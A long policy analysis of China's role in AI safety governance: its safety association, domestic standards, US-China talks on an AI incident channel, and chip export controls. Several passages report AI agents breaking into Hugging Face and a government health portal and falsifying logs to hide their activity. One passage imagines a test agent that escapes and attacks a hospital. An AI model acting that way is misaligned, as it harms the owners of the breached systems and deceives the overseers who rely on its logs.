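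The association's main early product was a six-point proposal, which it circulated in Paris. It called for early-warning thresholds for models that pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Such a rule could hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies usually release open-weight models, which nobody can recall after people have downloaded them. But Fu Ying, the association's best-known Chinese advocate, defended open models in a newspaper article about the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

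Singer and colleagues suggested that the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai would be an early test of the association's influence in China. At the conference, Beijing announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed WAICO. Both were offers to other governments and did not require Chinese developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

The shortage of joint testing is only partly China's choice, because foreign governments have also limited what CnAISDA can do. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it, and American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese military technology. Singapore has nonetheless worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

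### Company pledges and official guidance

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One was Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, but China's government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined around the time of the Paris summit. The signatories promised to publish how they would measure dangerous capabilities and what levels of risk they would consider intolerable. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

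That last promise comes closest to a costly commitment, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a profitable product. But the pledge is voluntary and lets each company set its own limits. It bound at most three Chinese companies and did not bind the Chinese state.

More of the industry signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They promised to test their models, including by red-teaming. Singer has called the similarity with Western pledges a "surprising consensus". China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, disputes this, pointing out that ten of the 17 companies contributed to a national standard that puts political content at the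 top of its list of safety risks.

There is little evidence that either pledge changed how companies test or release their models. A published safety framework would show only that a company had written one. Stronger evidence would be a delayed release, a feature removed after a failed test, or results that an outsider could reproduce.

Official Chinese guidance now covers the same dangers as the Western texts. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers loss of human control and AI's possible help in making weapons, as well as more ordinary problems such as biased or unreliable output. It also recommends grading risks so that the most serious receive the strictest treatment. Companies do not have to follow it, so it will matter mainly if regulators turn its categories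 into tests that models must pass before release, as they have already done for political content.

### What a "safe" model means in China

In Chinese rules for AI models, the term *anquan* covers both the fear that a model will do something dangerous and the fear that it will produce text that threatens the party. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document on generative AI services, addresses both, but one in much more detail than the other.

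A company that wants to train a chatbot on posts from an online forum must first assess the forum. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the forum as a source. Once the company has assembled all its training data, human checkers must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must pass.

The list of reasons for failing an item begins with violations of "core socialist values", though it also includes some that would be familiar in any country, such as discrimination. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the examples of these violations, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the nation's image. A post supporting Taiwanese independence would probably fail, but it is less clear whether a post with accurate instructions for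 growing a dangerous virus would, because the list was designed around illegal and offensive content.

TC260-003 does mention extreme risks, telling companies to treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". It also mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but TC260 removed this from a later draft, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A company can calculate whether its data passes the political check, but it has no comparable way to know whether it has been cautious enough about self-replication.

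The national standard that followed, in force since November 2025, keeps this emphasis. Developers must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and update it at least monthly. They must also file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before they can legally launch it. China Media Project studied sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped to write. Some of them treat the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

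China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but added official language about national unity. The sample is small, but the answers are what one would expect from companies that have to pass such tests.

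These rules require Chinese companies to pay for checks, discard useful data and wait for permission to launch. The government is therefore willing to slow its own developers when it considers a risk serious. So far it has done so mostly to protect the party's control of information, as Weiss and Wallace's idea of centrality would predict. Foreign negotiators who propose joint work on "safety" should specify which danger they mean, because the talks could otherwise turn to censorship.

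### What the documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence of how far Chinese and American thinking overlaps. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public, which makes the study a useful check on the summit texts.

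Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the two countries' views on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not calculate how often the people marking the passages agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on individual judgement.

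The overlap was strong on two risks (unreliable systems and too little information for users), on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting experts and industry. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits, and weak on liability, privacy and controls on inputs such as computing power.

The moderate results hide some important differences. Both countries' documents mention hazardous chemicals, but CAICT files them under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A 2023 executive order by President Biden addressed how much more AI would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to name a poison but helps plan its production could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. On audits, American companies promised independent testing, while an Alibaba white paper treats outside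 testing as an option for firms that lack the skills to do their own.

Because of the sample's makeup, part of the apparent agreement is between Chinese companies and an American administration that has left office. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. The American executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American ones, many of them in the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

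Even if two current laws matched perfectly, officials might enforce them differently, and the governments might differ in what they would sacrifice to reduce the risk. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that their method may miss how governments carry out policies, and that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. Their results help diplomats choose topics for a first meeting but are poor evidence that an agreement would survive a conflict with economic growth or national security.

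### Why China takes part

Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. The association's presentation fits this view. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. In June 2025 its website existed only in English, which would be odd if its main task were to change how Chinese developers behave. Taking part in safety discussions gave China standing while committing it to little, because the association had no power over companies.

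Chinese leaders have also expressed concern to audiences at home. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. This is better evidence that leaders perceive a threat than a speech at a foreign summit, because there is less international prestige to gain at home. But the same leaders want AI to revive economic growth, and they have not yet introduced a binding test for catastrophic risks.

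The scientists' concern looks sincere. Yao has helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers have called for limits that no AI system may cross. Wasil and Durgin collected many similar statements from senior Chinese experts, but they searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are.

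The scientists' work explains what the pursuit of standing does not, including why the association concentrates on catastrophic risks when newer institutes in France and India had moved away from them. It also explains the months of rumours and competing websites, which do not suggest a central plan. But the scientists needed official approval, and they got it for a body that could not restrict anyone. Most likely, they supplied the idea and the government accepted it because it brought international legitimacy with few drawbacks. The leaders' own worries probably made approval easier.

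Someone who thinks a single strategy explains China's positions could accept all of this and reply that Beijing simply found the scientists useful. Domestic regulation would be better evidence against that view than China signing another summit declaration. If China required its developers to pass a test of whether their models assist with biological weapons, with a pass mark as exact as the one for political content, Chinese companies would bear the cost whether or not any foreign government noticed.

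## US-China talks on AI risk

China has discussed AI risk with dozens of governments at the global summits and, mostly behind closed doors, with the United States alone. Officials from the two countries first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, after Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold talks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

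The dialogue restarted when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This was easier to discuss than the subjects raised in Geneva, because neither government had to accuse the other of anything.

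Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, mainly negotiate over trade, so having them also discuss AI accidents makes it easier for both sides to link the issue to tariffs. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, although the best estimates still put Chinese models months behind American ones.

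Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that they discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent's examples of risks included agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task largely on its own, for example by browsing websites and running programs.

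### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the incident channel during the visit of 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

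| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

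The accounts differ only on the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. It said it attached importance to the American position but kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

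The dispute could affect what the channel covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans in almost every field. By that definition, an ordinary agent that broke into a foreign computer network would not qualify. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the channel presumably covers current models. But a government that wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could exploit the ambiguity.

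The two governments are further apart on what the talks are for. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Writing the world's rules jointly with the United States would give China about as much international legitimacy as a bilateral dialogue could offer. But Trump told the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

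### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would go further than the incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong.

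Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, but Trump and Xi still talked for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. China reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and drug control, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not published its own account of the meeting by the following day.

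The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes a broader deal on AI safety, but that may be a loose description of the same understanding.

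It is unclear whether specialists held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. In September, The Korea Times assumed that the promised "exchange" would be the leaders' meeting. If so, the leaders had to cover AI, trade and Iran in an hour, too little time to compare methods of testing models. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What would trigger a notice, and who would send it

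Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA differ on how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

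Two recent incidents show how Triolo's and Chan's triggers differ. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. If the targets had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice in both cases. Chan's might have required none unless investigators found serious damage. A low threshold gives earlier warning and more practice using the channel, but it forces each government to admit more failures.

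Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might report an accident at one of its companies or an attack by criminals on its territory, but it would be unlikely to announce its own attack and might describe it as an accident. The channel would therefore be most useful for uncontrolled agents and non-state attackers, the risks Bessent named before the Washington summit.

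Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". That rule is fairly clear for a closed model, because the developer runs it on its own servers and can see what it is doing, but much less clear for an open-weight model. Suppose someone in Brazil downloads an Alibaba model and uses it to build an agent that damages a company in Texas. Alibaba may never find out. If responsibility follows the developer's nationality, China will have to report incidents it cannot observe. If it depends on where the model runs, China will not have to report incidents involving many of the systems its companies have released.

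The governments would also have to choose who runs each end of the channel. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. On the American side, CAISI already tests models. CnAISDA is the obvious Chinese counterpart, but it began without staff or power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration has that power but mostly polices political content. The Foreign Ministry is used to dealing with Washington but would depend on other agencies for information.

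These bodies can report only the incidents they hear about. Triolo says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Existing rules were written for other purposes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the operator is often the victim and may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

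### An agent in a foreign hospital

Chan's example of a serious incident is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills and a configuration error gives the agent internet access. The agent enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, and locks doctors out of patient records.

The hospital's technicians see an intrusion from an American cloud company's addresses and tell the Chinese authorities. Investigators now know that American machines have attacked a hospital, but not that nobody ordered the attack, so it looks to them like an act of hostility. The AI company's engineers may have noticed strange traffic without knowing whose network it reached.

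Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would send a notice as soon as the company reported that its agent had entered a Chinese network. Under Chan's, Washington would wait for evidence of serious harm, which the hospital has but the company lacks. In a useful notice, Washington would explain that the intrusion was an accident, list the accounts and addresses the agent used, give the Chinese technicians someone to call, and state whether the company had shut the agent down.

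The most useful information could be the hardest to share. If the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw, the hospital needs the details to close it. But American intelligence agencies might want to keep the flaw secret for their own operations, and the company might not want to reveal how well its agent can hack. Chinese officials might conceal which other hospitals use the same software, or how many patients were harmed, as officials concealed the danger of SARS in 2002. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

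Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the notice. The company could offer its logs as proof, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs. Beijing would have to judge the notice largely by whether earlier notices about smaller incidents had proved accurate. That need for a track record is an argument for Triolo's lower threshold.

If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital in Ohio instead, Beijing would have a stronger reason to stay silent. Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and an official admission could strengthen the case in Washington for tighter restrictions. But American investigators might trace the agent anyway, and Beijing's silence would then look like guilt. A promise not to punish honest notices would make reporting easier, but an American president might struggle to keep it after patients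 had died.

### Shared terms, but no slowdown

The two governments would handle the hospital case better if they had already agreed how serious such an event is. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. His proposal does not commit the government. But in early October a social media account run by the state broadcaster suggested that the November talks could cover standards for classifying and grading risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026). The idea therefore has at least some official tolerance. It also resembles the grading that TC260 recommends inside China.

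A simple version might have three levels. If an agent entered a foreign network but did no damage, technical staff would exchange details within a day. If a hospital lost its records, senior officials would speak within hours. The top level would cover incidents affecting nuclear command systems, which Sisson says should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Shared terms matter because *anquan* is so broad that a Chinese official could reasonably report a chatbot that spreads banned political material as an AI safety incident, and an American official would not know how to respond.

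Such a scheme would not require either country to give up any capability. Beijing has rejected calls to slow the development of frontier models, which would be more demanding. In remarks at the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should "develop well and manage well" AI. The state broadcaster explained that developing it well means technical progress and shared benefits, while managing it well means preventing misuse and loss of control. Risk management in this sense happens alongside development and does not slow it.

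China would gain little from a joint slowdown. If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would probably remain, and checking compliance could require foreigners to monitor Chinese data centres. China also has a good alternative to an agreement, since Chinese companies could catch up if American ones slowed down by themselves.

Trump told reporters after the September summit that the Chinese wanted to halt American AI progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. If Chinese officials asked for American restraint while refusing their own, that would be evidence for the single-strategy explanation. But Trump's account is hard to rely on, because he described long talks about superintelligence and then said that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject. Xinhua's summary of the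 agreement contains no request for American restraint.

### What the channel shows about motive

China could have agreed to the incident channel because it wanted prestige, feared accidents, or planned to gain status at America's expense. The agreement doesn't show whether China would cooperate without an audience, because the channel was announced publicly, even though its notices would probably be secret. The announcement, made during a state visit, let Xi present China as one of two great AI powers with equal responsibility for the technology.

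How China uses the channel would be more informative. Promptly reporting a dangerous failure at a Chinese company would win Beijing no praise and might bring new restrictions, so officials who did it would probably be more worried about the accident than about their image. If they only received American notices without sending any, they would learn about the weaknesses of their rival's most advanced systems while revealing none of their own, as the single-strategy explanation predicts. Any comparison of how many notices each side sends would have to account for the number of incidents on each side, because American companies may have more to report.

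Outsiders may never see the notices, but they could see signs of preparation, such as a Chinese rule requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents or a named office with engineers on duty. The channel also has to work during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

In November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls in the same week that Xi promised more cooperation on AI. China did not publicly make the AI talks depend on chips, which fits the claim that it decides issue by issue. But Beijing also wanted to keep Trump friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls. Cooperation on AI risk may have been part of that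 effort, in which case the two issues were linked.

The agreement is even weaker evidence of restraint, because neither government has to give up much to keep it. China and the United States can each keep the channel open while training any model they like, and a government that hides an incident may never be caught. Bessent presented this lack of constraint as a strength when he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

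Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes any limit unattractive to both countries. If he is right, the absence of limits is little evidence of China's intentions in particular, since Washington has not offered any either. One test of both governments' willingness to accept limits would be a rule requiring a company to suspend a model after a serious cross-border incident until the other government has received an explanation. Each country would risk losing the use of a valuable system, and the other could often check whether that system was still running.

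## China's response to hardware restrictions

China has objected for years to American chip controls, which, unlike the incident channel, deny it technology. Wanting the chips only partly explains China's conduct. In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but Beijing was holding up the imports even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips.

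### How the US controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export chips above set performance levels. It can review applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses, or case by case, meaning it can approve a sale if the exporter meets its conditions. The rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia needs a US licence to sell its advanced chips in China even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

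The bureau imposed these controls on advanced AI chips for the whole of China in October 2022 and closed loopholes a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said they aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture high-end chips. The limits on manufacturing equipment also slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Qiao-Franco and van Beek give the example of the Dutch government, which, under American pressure, restricted exports to China by ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. They think such bans exposed risky dependencies and gave Chinese diplomacy the practical goal of escaping limits on development and avoiding isolation.

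Chinese companies could still use American chips in other countries, so Washington gradually extended the controls abroad. The Biden administration issued a much wider set of rules in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce them. It did keep an older licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered (Hogan Lovells, 2026). A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for controlled chips, just as one in Shanghai would. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026.

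Chinese companies could still rent advanced computing power from foreign data centres until a US rule of 16 November 2026 restricted the practice. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping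 to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

In July 2025, Washington began letting Nvidia sell China some weaker or older chips, even as it tightened the rules abroad. These relaxations are especially informative because they show how Beijing responds when it can choose to accept American chips.

### Sales bans, tracking and mutual verification

A government could oppose controls aimed at itself without objecting to tracking features in chips or to checks that apply equally to every country. Chinese officials have said a great deal about the controls and less about tracking. They have apparently said nothing in public about checks that would apply to every country.

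In November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, the Foreign Ministry condemned the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development" in a paper on AI ethics submitted in Geneva. Sihao Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces the same complaint through 2023, when China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to seek technological hegemony and Xi demanded equal rights to develop and use AI in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Huang thinks China used this language both to win favour among developing countries and to fight the chip controls. The tone has since hardened. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman calls the November 2026 rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

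Chinese officials object to chip tracking on security grounds. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks in export-controlled AI chips, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring such checks. In one common design, a chip answers a coded message from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message left, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

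Chinese officials treat location tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same danger, although a location check alone does not let anyone switch a chip off from abroad. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden means of access that would let a manufacturer control a device remotely. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of its H20 chip. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited both the American tracking proposals and claims by American experts that remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors (Fortune, 2025).

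Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States would have to accept the same checks as China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which the countries that can make AI chips build verification functions into a significant share of their data-centre chips. Each country uses these functions to show the others that it is keeping the agreed rules. The chips do not enforce the rules, but a country that breaks them or refuses to prove compliance can expect the others to stop complying too.

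*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme needs special-purpose equipment in the data centres and a separate facility, checked and trusted by both sides, that can analyse sensitive information without revealing it. China might still see equal rules as unequal, because if American chips supply most of its AI computing power, it would be relying on its rival's hardware for accurate reports. The checks would probably also be intrusive, because they would have to work against a government that might spend billions of dollars on evading them, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes.

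The Chinese government appears to have made no public statement for or against such a scheme. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects Chinese statements in favour of international AI rules up to July 2026. It includes Xi's call for "technological monitoring" and a UN ambassador's wish for a "stop button", but nothing on verification through chips. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it had good reason to include such a statement if it knew of one.

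The closest expert view comes from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose May 2026 article is translated in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. She favours mutual exchanges on incident reports and model testing, but says China would not accept technology reviews or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her position leaves room for rules the two countries write together. But Cai was not discussing chips, and she does not speak for the government. Anyone who claims that China has rejected reciprocal verification is probably extrapolating from its objections to American tracking proposals.

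### The H20

Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023 as a weaker chip for the Chinese market, after Washington banned the company from selling its better chips there. Washington also banned the H20 in April 2025 but allowed it again in July, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. If Beijing had objected only to the ban, it would presumably have welcomed the July decision.

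China's Commerce Ministry denied that China had asked for the H20 chip. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that scepticism in China rose sharply after Bessent and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly defended the sale. They said that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could help curb the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. The Cyberspace Administration issued its summons at the end of the month.

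Chinese buyers had reason to take the summons seriously, even though it was not a penalty. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, and failed them after seven weeks. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron from their supply chains, and private companies also became wary of Micron.

By November 2025, Beijing had barred China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% a few years earlier to almost nothing. American bans started the decline, and Beijing's ban helped prevent a recovery.

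### The H200

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) reported planned first deliveries of 40,000 to 80,000 chips, but Beijing had not yet approved any purchase. Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips.

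The American offer also came with conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and exporters had to give the US government lists of intended remote users in China, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The chips therefore had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Chinese government was reportedly worried that they contained hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

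Reports conflict on how Beijing first responded. Reuters reported in January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand Nvidia H200 chips, while 80,000 Hours says the government told companies to hold off. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Engadget, citing Reuters, says the buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was responding to unexplained changes on the American side.

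Beijing later let some chips in. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, less than a third of the number later waiting in Hong Kong. By early November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and smaller quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

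Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. This figure covers all Hopper chips, not only the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, the day after the new American rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. While the halt lasts, outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing would have admitted more chips.

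When Washington relaxed its restriction on H200 chips, Beijing limited imports. It allowed the chips mainly for training, where Chinese chips have yet to match them, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers.

Chinese companies wanted more American chips than the ration allowed. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The orders show that Chinese companies still want American hardware, but the Chinese government may not let the cards in. This is an example of what Weiss and Wallace call heterogeneity, because companies that build models want the best chips available, while Chinese chipmakers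 want those companies as customers.

### China's own export controls

In July 2023, China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. It has since added more controls after several American measures. China also has a near-monopoly on processing rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

| US measure | Chinese measure | Status in late November 2026 |
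|---|---|---|
| Wider chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths, April 2025 | China promised general licences for rare earths in late 2025 |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, batteries and related technology, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

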